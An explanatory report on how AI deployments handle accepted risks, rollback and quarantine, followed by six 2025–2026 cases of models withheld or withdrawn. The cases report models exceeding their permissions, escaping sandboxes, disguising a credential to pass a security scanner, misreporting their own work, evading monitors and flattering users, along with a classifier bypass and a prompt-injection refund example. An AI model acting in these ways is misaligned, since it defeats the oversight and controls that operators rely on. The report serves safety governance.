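A list of accepted risks can become a way to approve known problems. Once a fault has an owner and a reassuring label, people may treat it as dealt with and carry it into the next release. Anthropic's investigation offers some support for this worry. The company had described milder forms of both problems in earlier system cards, but the models later caused more serious incidents.

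Barrett and colleagues raise a related concern, that safety documents can stop reflecting what decision-makers understand. Teams work under time pressure, and AI can write a coherent document that nobody has thought through.

People can only reopen a risk that someone has recorded. Because Anthropic had described the milder behaviour, it could compare the new incidents with the old ones and recognise that they were worse. Publication also lets outsiders object. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he was sceptical of these reports at first but now thinks he was wrong, because Anthropic has revealed alarming facts that it didn't have to disclose.

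A list of near misses is worth keeping, but each entry also needs a condition that forces someone to act. For example, the entry for a model guessing passwords could require a new review after three more attempts or one successful login. Srivastava's default response to repeated near misses is to stop expanding the system's use, fix the problem and have someone independent retest it.

Barrett and colleagues also propose that the approver write down what they don't understand and whether it matters. That could make it harder to sign a list without reading it. Barrett and colleagues designed tests of the approver's understanding but haven't tried them on anyone. Srivastava hasn't tested his records either, and lists as an open question whether filling one in changes any decision.

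Expiry dates could also become a formality. If the payments engineer can renew an exception by typing in a new date, the exception is permanent in practice. The shop could require new evidence for each renewal and a different approver for the second renewal.

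## How rollback and quarantine are triggered

A condition in a risk record only protects people if someone acts on it. The furniture shop might write in its record that a leaked address requires an immediate review, but it also has to decide who hears about the leak, what that person may switch off, and how quickly.

### From a signal to a response

Four kinds of event usually start the process: a live measure crosses its limit, a safeguard fails a retest, evidence expires, or someone reports an incident. Srivastava proposes default responses, which the organisation writes into its monitoring plan before release:

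| Signal | Default response |
|---|---|
| A severe or irreversible harm occurs | Stop the system until a review is complete |
| A safeguard against such a harm fails a drill or retest | Escalate to someone with more authority, and stop if it was the only barrier |
| A live measure crosses its limit without causing harm | Escalate to the risk's owner, and restrict use if the limit concerns how many people or transactions are exposed |
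| Evidence passes its review date | Reassess it; the claim stands until the retest deadline but can't justify wider use |
| Evidence expires, or a change invalidates it | Treat the claim as unresolved; if it concerns a severe harm, allow only limited use, and only if a tested control still blocks the harm |
| Near misses of the same kind recur | Fix the fault and retest independently before expanding use |
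| Alerts outnumber what reviewers can read | Escalate |

Nobody has tested these defaults on a real system. Their weakest point is "escalate", which blocks any new use but lets the existing use continue. If a refund safeguard fails a drill on Friday evening and the responsible manager is away, the assistant could keep issuing refunds all weekend. The shop should let its duty manager restrict the assistant first and escalate afterwards.

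Srivastava also gives a formula for how often a response works. If d is the chance that monitoring detects a failure, t the chance that someone then intervenes in time, and c the chance that a timely intervention contains it, the response works with probability d × t × c. In an invented example, the highest values are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8, which give 0.576, so about 42% of failures would still escape containment. If nobody may act at night, t is zero for any failure that does its damage before morning, so better detection won't help.

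Automatic rules suit responses that are fast and easy to reverse. If version 15 tries to open another customer's order, for example, the order system can switch off the assistant's lookups and page the duty manager. If the alarm was false, customers only lose order lookups for an hour. A full rollback can disrupt more, so the shop may want a person to make that decision. Lonkar recommends that every mandatory check have a named owner and a stated action for when it fails, which settles these questions before an alarm goes off.

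### Removing, demoting or restricting a version

In the staged process that Qin and colleagues tested on a simulated robot arm, the operator can either remove a failing version at once and restore the earlier one, or demote the failing version to a shadow run or isolated sandbox tests. The process also judges each version for a particular setting. It may accept a version in simulation but reject it for a workspace shared with people, so an operator could restrict a doubtful version to the lower-risk setting.

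The shop could respond in similar ways. It would remove version 15 if that version leaked an address. If version 15's answers became vague, the shop could move it back to shadow mode and compare its answers with version 14's. If version 15 made mistakes only with refunds, it could keep answering delivery questions. But restriction works only if the fault stays within the restricted task, and a version that misreads the returns page may misread the delivery page too.

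Before activating a new version, Qin and colleagues also check whether the system could recover if that version failed. They ask whether the operator could restore the old version, whether the arm could still stop safely, and whether the system would detect the failure. A version can go live on the condition that a rollback is ready or a supervisor is watching.

The staged process prevented unsafe activations in the experiment, but it was less reliable at undoing an upgrade. Even in a simulator, rollback succeeded in only 79.8% of the scenarios where a version's behaviour drifted after activation. An operator should therefore rehearse rollbacks and have a way to stop the system that doesn't depend on restoring anything.

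### An automated rule tested on changing data

Sadeghian and colleagues automated the whole decision for predictive models. Their system can continue, retrain the model, alert a person or roll back, and it is always in one of five states:

- **Serving.** The current model handles every case.
- **Small canary.** A retrained model handles 20% of cases.
- **Full canary.** The retrained model handles every case while the old one runs in the background for comparison.
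- **Soft hold.** After a rollback for poor accuracy, the system can't retrain for a fixed period unless the restored model gets much worse.
- **Hard hold.** After a rollback for corrupted input data, the system can't retrain until the data have stayed clean for a while or a time limit passes.

During either canary, the system rolls back if the new model is more than three percentage points less accurate than the old one, if the new model does worse than always guessing the most common answer, or if the input data keep looking corrupted. It also rolls back as a precaution if the correct answers take too long to arrive.

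The researchers used 13 streams of tabular data, none of which involved a language model. Eight were public datasets on subjects such as electricity prices, flight delays and insect sensors, and the other five were versions of these with added faults.

By default, the comparison window lasted for 300 labelled cases in the small canary and 600 in the full one. The system's score was the number of correct predictions minus penalties for retraining, alerts and rollbacks. Oddly, both halving and doubling the window lengths improved the average score by a little over 2% on four streams. On two insect streams, neither change had a clear effect.

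The rollback margin mattered less consistently. Replacing the three-point margin with one point or five made no clear difference on the first four streams, but one point was better on the insect streams. Across all the settings the researchers varied, 10 of 21 changes helped one group of streams on average and hurt the other. A team therefore has to test several values on its own data instead of copying these.

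One reason is that conditions can change after the window closes. Sadeghian and colleagues point out that a precise measurement on 300 cases can still mislead about the next 10,000. A longer window also delays the decision. With the default settings and correct answers arriving 800 cases late, the two canaries took about 3,700 cases, including 1,600 spent waiting for those answers.

Rollback also did badly at its main purpose, which was to catch models retrained on subtly corrupted data. It fired after the corruption began in 22 of 30 runs, but the system still scored about 8% lower than one that simply retrained whenever it detected a change. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rollback, because the system's other rules also left new models with less data to learn from.

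Some evidence supports the two kinds of hold. When a real change arrived soon after a spell of corrupted data, a fixed waiting period blocked retraining in all 30 runs. The hard hold had already ended in all 30, and accuracy was 67% with it, compared with 62% with the fixed wait. But the researchers built that stream after their planned test found no difference, so the result shows only that the design can help. This suggests that the cause of a rollback should determine what happens next. The shop can resume updates once a broken document feed is clean, but waiting won't improve a new model that caused the problem itself.

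This system can roll back only during a canary. The Christmas returns error appeared three weeks after version 15 became the default. By then, the system could only have sent an alert or trained a replacement. A language-model product needs a rollback trigger that stays active after full release.

It also needs a better trigger than disagreement between versions. Sadeghian and colleagues rejected using disagreement alone because a correct new model will often disagree with an outdated one. If the shop shortened its returns period and only version 15 reflected the change, frequent disagreement with version 14 would be a good sign.

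### Choosing between false alarms and delay

Suppose staff check 100 of version 15's conversations every day, and 4% normally contain a wrong answer. A fault raises this to 10%. At 40,000 conversations a month, the fault causes about 80 extra wrong answers a day. The shop has to decide how many wrong answers in the sample should trigger a rollback:

| Rollback rule | False alarms a year | Average delay | Extra wrong answers before rollback |
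|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or more in a day's 100 | 39 | 1.1 days | 91 |
| 10 or more in a day's 100 | 2.5 | 1.8 days | 146 |
| 28 or more in four days' 400 | 0.3 | 4.1 days | 325 |
| 7 or more in 100, then 7 or more in another 100 the same day | 4.1 | 1.3 days | 103 |

These figures assume that conversations are independent, that staff judge them correctly, and that the fault starts at the beginning of a batch.

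With the limit at seven, the shop would roll back a healthy version about every nine days, and staff would soon stop trusting the alarm. Waiting for 400 conversations almost eliminates false alarms but lets through more than three times as many wrong answers. Checking a second 100 conversations keeps most of the first rule's speed and removes about nine in ten of its false alarms. On ordinary days, staff would do the extra check about 11% of the time.

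The shop shouldn't wait for a full sample if the harm is serious. One confirmed leak is enough reason to switch off order lookups. It also shouldn't recalculate the result every hour and act as soon as it crosses the threshold, because repeated checks cause extra errors here too. Sadeghian and colleagues check their canaries early in this way but don't claim a known error rate for the rule.

### Restoring everything the old version depended on

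Restoring the old weights may not restore the old behaviour, because behaviour depends on every part of the configuration that Alenezi lists. If the shop has changed any other part since version 14 was live, rolling back the weights creates a combination nobody has tested.

Suppose the shop's order tool started reporting prices in pence when version 15 arrived. Only version 15's prompt explains the change, so after a rollback, version 14 would tell a customer that her £45 lamp cost £4,500. A rollback can also break search, less visibly. Many assistants find documents by comparing embeddings, and an index built with one embedding model may not work with another. If the index was rebuilt with a new model for version 15, version 14 would still get pages back, but they could be the wrong ones.

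A fault can persist after rollback through saved memories. If version 15 saved a note that a customer qualifies for the Christmas returns period, version 14 may read the note and approve the refund. The shop should set aside memories written since the fault began rather than delete them all, which would also lose correct information, such as a customer's request not to be phoned.

A rollback should leave some parts as they are. The order database has to stay current, and restoring old permissions could reopen a security hole that the shop has since closed. Lonkar counts governance constraints as part of an agent's configuration, so a script that restores the whole configuration could undo them without anyone noticing. Qin and colleagues require the operator to check the runtime's policies again after restoring a robot's old skill, and the shop needs a similar check.

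The shop should keep version 14 working with the current tools while it is the designated replacement. Before each tool or index change, the shop can run a short set of tests on both versions. If version 14 fails, the shop should repair it or choose another replacement before making the change.

### What rollback cannot undo

A rollback can't reverse actions already taken, so the operator needs to know beforehand which ones are hard to undo. Srivastava sorts an agent's actions into four classes: those with no outside effect, those a system can reverse automatically, those that take effort or compensation to reverse, and those nobody can reverse. The operator then chooses the class at which a person must approve the action. For the shop, checking a delivery date has no outside effect, a refund takes effort to recover, and disclosing an address can't be undone.

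The shop also needs a log linking every action to the version that took it. After the Christmas error, staff would use the log to find the affected orders and decide which customers to contact. Without it, they might have to check every refund since version 15's release.

Open weights, which anyone can download, limit rollback even more. The developer can remove the download page, stop its own hosted service and publish a corrected model, but people with copies can keep running the old one and remove its safeguards. Publishing weights therefore can't be undone, even if only 5% of users receive them at first. The developer can use a hosted canary to look for ordinary faults before publication.

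People may also have relied on the failed version. A customer who was told she had until January to return a chair may have stopped looking for the receipt. A business customer may have built its ordering process around the assistant's answers. Restoring version 14 fixes neither problem, and could make things worse if the first customer then gets a reply saying that nobody promised her anything. The shop has to contact the affected customers, and may decide to honour the promise.

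### Checking the earlier version's evidence

The evidence that the previous version is "known good" may be out of date. Sadeghian and colleagues warn that automatic rollback can silently restore a model whose known faults were the reason for retraining. If the shop built version 15 because version 14 leaked addresses, version 14 is a poor choice for an emergency rollback.

The evidence for version 14 may also have expired. Suppose the shop ran its forced-refund tests on both versions before a two-week shadow run. The canary then took 30 days, and the Christmas error appeared 21 days after full release. The test results are now 65 days old, and refund evidence expires after 60. Address test results last 90 days, so they are still current if nothing they depend on has changed. The shop could restore version 14 to answer questions and have staff issue refunds until it repeats the expired tests.

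It would be better to avoid this by repeating version 14's refund tests before day 60. Version 14 serves nobody, but the shop is relying on it as a safeguard and needs evidence that it works.

If no version has valid evidence, the shop should first remove the assistant's powers that the missing evidence covered. Tested controls outside the model may be enough to let the assistant keep answering questions. If they aren't, the shop needs a fallback, and Alenezi lists fixed rules, stored responses and simpler models as options. A phone line and a returns page written by staff would serve the shop well enough for a few days. The fallback needs its own tests, since a stored answer can also be out of date.

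Switching a system off can also be dangerous. An operator can't simply shut down an assistant that directs callers reporting gas leaks if nobody else can answer the calls. The operator would have to compare the available versions quickly, checking first for the fault that caused the emergency, and run the least dangerous one under close human supervision. This would need a temporary exception under Srivastava's rules.

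### Returning from quarantine

Before quarantining a version, the team should save its exact configuration, memory and logs. Investigators may need all of them to reproduce the fault, and a hurried cleanup could destroy them.

Srivastava proposes six stages after a failure: discover it, reproduce it, contain it, fix it, verify the fix and learn from it. The team must meet a condition at each stage before moving on. Although containment comes third, his default after a serious harm is to switch the system off immediately, without waiting to reproduce the fault. For severe or irreversible harms, the people who verify the fix can't be the people who made it. The last stage requires at least one change to the evaluation, such as adding a new test or withdrawing old evidence.

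His invented refund agent shows how limited a successful return can be. In 3 of 20 tests, instructions hidden in a retrieved note made the agent request a refund over the limit. After the team added the server check described earlier, the notes still triggered these requests, but the check blocked every one. The independent reviewer also tested legitimate requests, because a server that refused every refund would pass the attack test too. The agent still returned to only 5% of support requests for 30 days, because there was no evidence from realistic use that it never completed an unauthorised refund.

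A repaired version starts again as a new candidate, but an unchanged version may need fewer steps to return if the fault lay elsewhere. For example, version 15 could return with a corrected Christmas page, but the shop would have to repeat the returns tests because the corrected page makes a new configuration. If the alarm was false, the shop should record why and check that the version's evidence is still current before restoring it.

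The hardest case is a serious fault that nobody can reproduce. If version 15 leaked an address once in 10,000 conversations, the shop would need about 30,000 trials without a leak to show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen, and even the lower rate might be too high. The shop would do better to retest the order system's own block on access to other customers' records. Until the block passes, version 15 should have no access to orders, even if it resumes answering questions about sofas.

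## Cases of models withheld, restricted or withdrawn

OpenAI and Anthropic have both had to stop, limit or withdraw models. Six cases between April 2025 and November 2026 have enough public detail to show what evidence the company had, who found the problem, and what changed before the model returned or a successor replaced it. The public was already using the model in three of these cases, and the company stepped in before release in the other three. Most of the detail comes from the companies themselves.

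### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025. About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports that it praised almost any idea and even supported delusions.

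OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update generally did well in offline tests, and that the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI's researchers were already studying related problems, but the release process had no test for sycophancy. The company released the update because it gave more weight to the good test results than to the testers' doubts.

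The A/B test results were weaker evidence than they looked because the test measured success partly with ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which OpenAI had also used for a new training reward. OpenAI believes that this reward and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. A model that has learned to win approval will probably do well on a test of approval, whether or not its answers are better. To avoid this, a team needs at least one measure that plays no part in training, such as how often the model agrees with a user who is plainly wrong.

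OpenAI also tests many small changes separately before combining them into one model. In its early assessment, each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they may have made the model flatter users. OpenAI tested the combined model, but not for flattery.

By Sunday 27 April, user feedback and OpenAI's own monitoring had made the problem with the update clear. That night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the damage, and on Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days. The rollout was too fast to limit the damage, because it reached all users about two days before OpenAI recognised the fault. If OpenAI had held the update at 5% of users over that weekend, about 25 million weekly users would have had it instead of 500 million, though this smaller group would also have sent fewer complaints.

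OpenAI restored the earlier version and set no conditions for re-releasing the update. It promised to test later updates for sycophancy and, in some cases, to try them with volunteers before launch. It also said that problems such as deception or poor reliability could now block a launch even when A/B test results were good. Previously, it had used its hallucination and deception tests more to track progress than to block releases.

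### Faults in the servers that ran Claude

In August 2025, some of Anthropic's models got worse although nobody had released a new version of them. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the decline to three faults in the software that serves the models:

- **Routing.** From 5 August, some short requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for very long ones. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread its traffic increased the share, which peaked at 16% two days later.
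- **Corrupted output.** From 25 August, a wrong setting made some models occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code.
- **Lost words.** In late August, engineers removed a workaround because they thought they had fixed the bug behind it. The workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug, which sometimes made a model drop the most probable next word.

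Users noticed the faults before Anthropic did and began complaining in early August. Anthropic couldn't tell their reports from the usual variation in feedback and didn't open an investigation until late in the month. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reported that the company admitted the faults had gone unnoticed internally for too long.

Anthropic's checks, which included benchmarks, safety tests and small canary deployments, missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so a damaged answer can still be correct. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, especially when users had not reported them.

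A fault that affects 0.8% of requests is also very hard to see in an average. If 5% of answers are normally wrong and misrouting doubles that rate for the affected requests, the overall rate rises only to 5.04%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, a team would need to check about 4.7 million answers from before the fault began and as many from after. If the team already suspected the routing, it could compare the misrouted requests with the others directly and would need only about 430 answers from each group.

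The share of requests also understates how many people the fault affected. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some people had a run of bad answers while others saw nothing wrong.

Anthropic kept the models in service and reversed the changes to the systems around them. It stopped the corrupted output on 2 September, after eight days, and began fixing the routing on 4 September, after 30 days. It reversed the third change for one model on 4 September and for another on 12 September. It couldn't reproduce that bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there too as a precaution. According to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the company reported on 12 September that it had dealt with all three causes, then monitored for five more days before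 closing the incident.

Anthropic has since added a pre-deployment check for unexpected characters. It also promised more sensitive tests and continuous quality tests on the live systems, which could have exposed the routing fault. A list of dependencies might not have prevented the third fault, because nobody knew that the workaround had a second effect.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It had the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5 but much stronger safeguards, including classifiers that block requests for help with hacking. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

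Three days later, the US government placed export controls on both models. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* attributes the order to the Department of Commerce. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order required the company to keep foreign nationals from using the models, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off all users.

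Anthropic says the order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to older and weaker models. Several found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code.

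Anthropic concludes that the method gave access only to routine defensive work. It had set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin, and it says the method unblocked only requests within that margin. If so, the safeguards still protected against the most serious harms, and the worldwide suspension was out of proportion to the fault. But Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, and its comparison shows only that these particular outputs added little to what attackers could already get. A more skilled user of the same method might have obtained something worse.

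Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved this on 26 June. The government then lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, as Android Authority's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back, and that's no fairy tale* (2026) also reported.

Anthropic describes several steps connected with Fable 5's return but doesn't say which ones the government demanded. It worked with the government on a new classifier that, by Anthropic's figures, blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases. Fable 5 passes the blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model. Researchers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to major new models and their safeguards,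 and to tell it quickly about serious bypasses.

The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. A company that had tested Fable 5 on coding in early June therefore needed new quality tests in July, although the weights were the same.

Part of the disruption arose because the government ordered a restriction on some users and Anthropic had no way to apply it to them alone. The two sides also had no agreed measure of how serious a bypass was. Anthropic has begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker still has to do, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon method would score low on added ability. A shared scale could let a developer and a government agree in advance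 which scores justify a suspension, though they could still disagree about how to score a particular bypass.

### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI stopped another model before public release, while a limited number of its staff were using it under monitoring. The general-purpose model was built to work alone for very long periods and had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. The only account of what went wrong is OpenAI's own, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026.

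OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed that the new model often kept trying when it met a restriction, whereas earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user. In one exercise, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to an internal Slack channel, although the exercise's public instructions called for posting them on GitHub, a code-sharing website. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and then posted the results on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

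In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions. A security scanner blocked its first attempt, so it disguised a login credential to get past the scanner. OpenAI's controls mostly checked one action at a time, and each step could look acceptable even when the whole sequence was not.

Of the six cases, this one most resembles the architecture problem described earlier. The old tests relied on the assumption that a blocked model would stop trying, which was false for a model built to persist.

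OpenAI paused the model's internal use. It turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks. It also built a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session until the user has checked it. OpenAI tested the monitor and other safeguards by replaying a small set of the tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access.

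The replay is weak evidence about new kinds of failure, because OpenAI designed the safeguards after seeing the earlier failures. The "low severity" label also understates at least one case, in which the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop. The command did no damage only because it timed out.

OpenAI does not say when it paused or restored access, so outsiders cannot tell how long the model was out of use. By 20 July, access had been back for several weeks, and OpenAI had seen no serious attempt to get around the new safeguards in that time.

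### The Hugging Face breach and GPT-6 Astra

That same month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. Immediately afterwards, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then checked each piece of work before letting it resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release.

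OpenAI used to concentrate its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluation that involves tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. For the most urgent alerts, staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. The work could therefore continue for up to an hour after the detection, which is as long as the long-running model needed to find a way out of its sandbox. Monitoring also adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

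OpenAI says its later tests suggest that the safeguards it already used on public models would have prevented the breach. If so, OpenAI had the necessary safeguards but was not applying them to models under test.

Meanwhile, OpenAI was developing GPT-6 Astra, which played no part in the breach. On 7 August, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for hacking. OpenAI's own tests and experts had found that Astra might be too capable for the existing controls, though it had not malfunctioned. The company paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported the decision the same day.

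By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which asks a model to write attacks for known software flaws. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second version of the test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. In separate expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and an operating system and turned them into working attacks.

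OpenAI then had to show that its safeguards were strong enough. Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also recreated the conditions of the Hugging Face breach, with tempting targets placed around very hard tasks. With its usual safeguards off, Sol tried to reach the targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI's post doesn't give the number of tests, so readers can't calculate an upper bound on how often Astra might try.

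Astra's public release began on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. Fortune (2026) had reported on 1 September that the launch was a few weeks late. The main version came with extra restrictions, and only a small group could use Astra's full hacking abilities. That group included the US government and companies that protect critical systems, though OpenAI declined to name the companies. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) also reported the limits. OpenAI planned to widen access through a programme for defenders.

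OpenAI chose who could use Astra's most dangerous abilities, unlike in an ordinary canary release. It also set up monitoring for all public use of Astra that involves tools, but its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when instructed to.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but decided against it while the model was still a candidate in internal testing. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model was expected to be much better at handling tasks without help.

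Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, confirmed the decision on 28 September. In a statement quoted by CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorization or on telling users what work it had done. The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* adds that the model sometimes acted without permission and was not always honest about what it had or hadn't done.

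Jain described a trade-off in how models respond to obstacles. A model that stops at the first one, which OpenAI calls laziness, is safe but not very useful, while one that keeps going may do something nobody authorized. If the furniture shop's refund service were down, a lazy assistant would give up, and a very persistent one might look for another way to move the money. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, but OpenAI did not let this offset its faults. In Lonkar's terms, OpenAI treated staying within bounds as a protected measure.

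OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, 50 days after it confirmed the decision. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company had scrapped the earlier version to establish stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section titled "Blocker Deception", which sounds similar to the misreporting in 6.1. Jain's statement gave no pass mark, so outsiders can't tell from it how far 6.1 fell short or what its successor had to achieve.

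A different model caused the training pause that became public in the same week. In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, some agents escaped their sandboxes and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws, cut off internet access and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after stopping.

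### Comparing the six cases

| Case | State when the problem appeared | Who found it | Did existing tests cover it? | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Default | Users and OpenAI | No | Withdrawn after about 5 days |
| Claude server faults | Default | Users | Yes, but not sensitively enough | 8 to 30 days before the first fixes |
| Claude Fable 5 | Public release | Amazon researchers | Yes, but they missed this method | Suspended after 3 days; back 19 days later |
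| Long-running model | Limited internal use | OpenAI | No | Not stated |
| GPT-6 Astra | In development | OpenAI | Yes | Released 27 days after the warning |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Candidate | OpenAI | Yes | Successor released 50 days later |

Tests before release led OpenAI to hold back two of the six models, Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra. In both cases the company was looking for a kind of problem it already knew about. It had defined a Critical level for hacking long before Astra reached it. By the time it tested GPT-6.1 Astra, it had spent the summer dealing with models that exceeded their permissions, and had written new tests for this. OpenAI hasn't said that the model failed those tests, but the earlier incidents probably made the company better at recognising the fault.

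The GPT-4o case is different because expert testers noticed something before launch. OpenAI could have spent a few days finding out what was bothering them, although a company that delayed every release over such vague unease would release very little. A gate that allows an inconclusive result would have given OpenAI a reason to investigate.

The long-running model, Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra all caused concern before any public release. A gate at launch would have come too late to prevent the post on GitHub. With Astra, OpenAI introduced an alignment test that a model must pass before internal use.

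In the two cases where a deployed model's answers got worse, detection took longer than repair. OpenAI took about three days to recognise the GPT-4o problem and one to reverse it. Anthropic's routing fault started several weeks before the company opened an investigation, and Anthropic began fixing it within about a week or two of doing so. A better way to connect users' complaints with recent changes would have saved more time than a faster rollback.

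No developer blamed any of these faults on a new internal model architecture. The cases therefore provide only an indirect test, through the long-running model, of the argument that such a change makes old results unreliable.

### What case reports can't show

These cases can't show how often gates fail unnoticed. If a model passes its tests with a fault that nobody finds, there is no incident to report. The public record also rarely includes the total number of releases, which is needed to calculate a failure rate.

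The GPT-4o case comes closest to providing a withdrawal rate. OpenAI had made five major updates to the model in about a year. If the April update, which it withdrew, was one of the five, the known withdrawal rate was 20%. With so few updates, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from 0.5% to 72%. This range covers only faults serious and obvious enough to make OpenAI withdraw an update.

Faults that users can easily spot, such as constant flattery or Thai characters in an English sentence, are much more likely to lead to cases like these. If an update made a model slightly worse at noticing dangerous drug interactions, each patient would see one plausible answer and have nothing to compare it with.

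Some failures have come to light only because someone looked for them. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI reviewed its models' past activity and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents. In a separate pilot review, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that would have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Anthropic's classifier gap, which lasted eleven months, is another example. These examples can't be used to estimate a failure rate, but they are good evidence that the list of published cases is incomplete.

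All six cases also come from two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. This doesn't mean they are less careful than their competitors, because any cases at a company that publishes nothing would be missing from the count. The Korea Times mentions that systems from Google and Meta had also got into other companies' systems during tests.

The companies also choose what to disclose. OpenAI left out the dates of the long-running model's pause, and Anthropic itself ran the comparisons that made the Fable 5 bypass look minor. The successes are just as hard to check. The public never used GPT-6.1 Astra, so there is no outcome to show whether the model was dangerous or OpenAI was stricter than it needed to be after a difficult summer.

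A developer could estimate how much its gates miss by planting known faults in candidates and counting how many get through. It could also have two teams search the same release separately. If one team found ten faults, the other found eight, and four were on both lists, the usual estimate would be 20 faults in total, with six still undiscovered. This assumes that the faults one team found were no easier than the rest for the other team to find. In practice both teams would probably find the obvious faults, so the true total would be higher.
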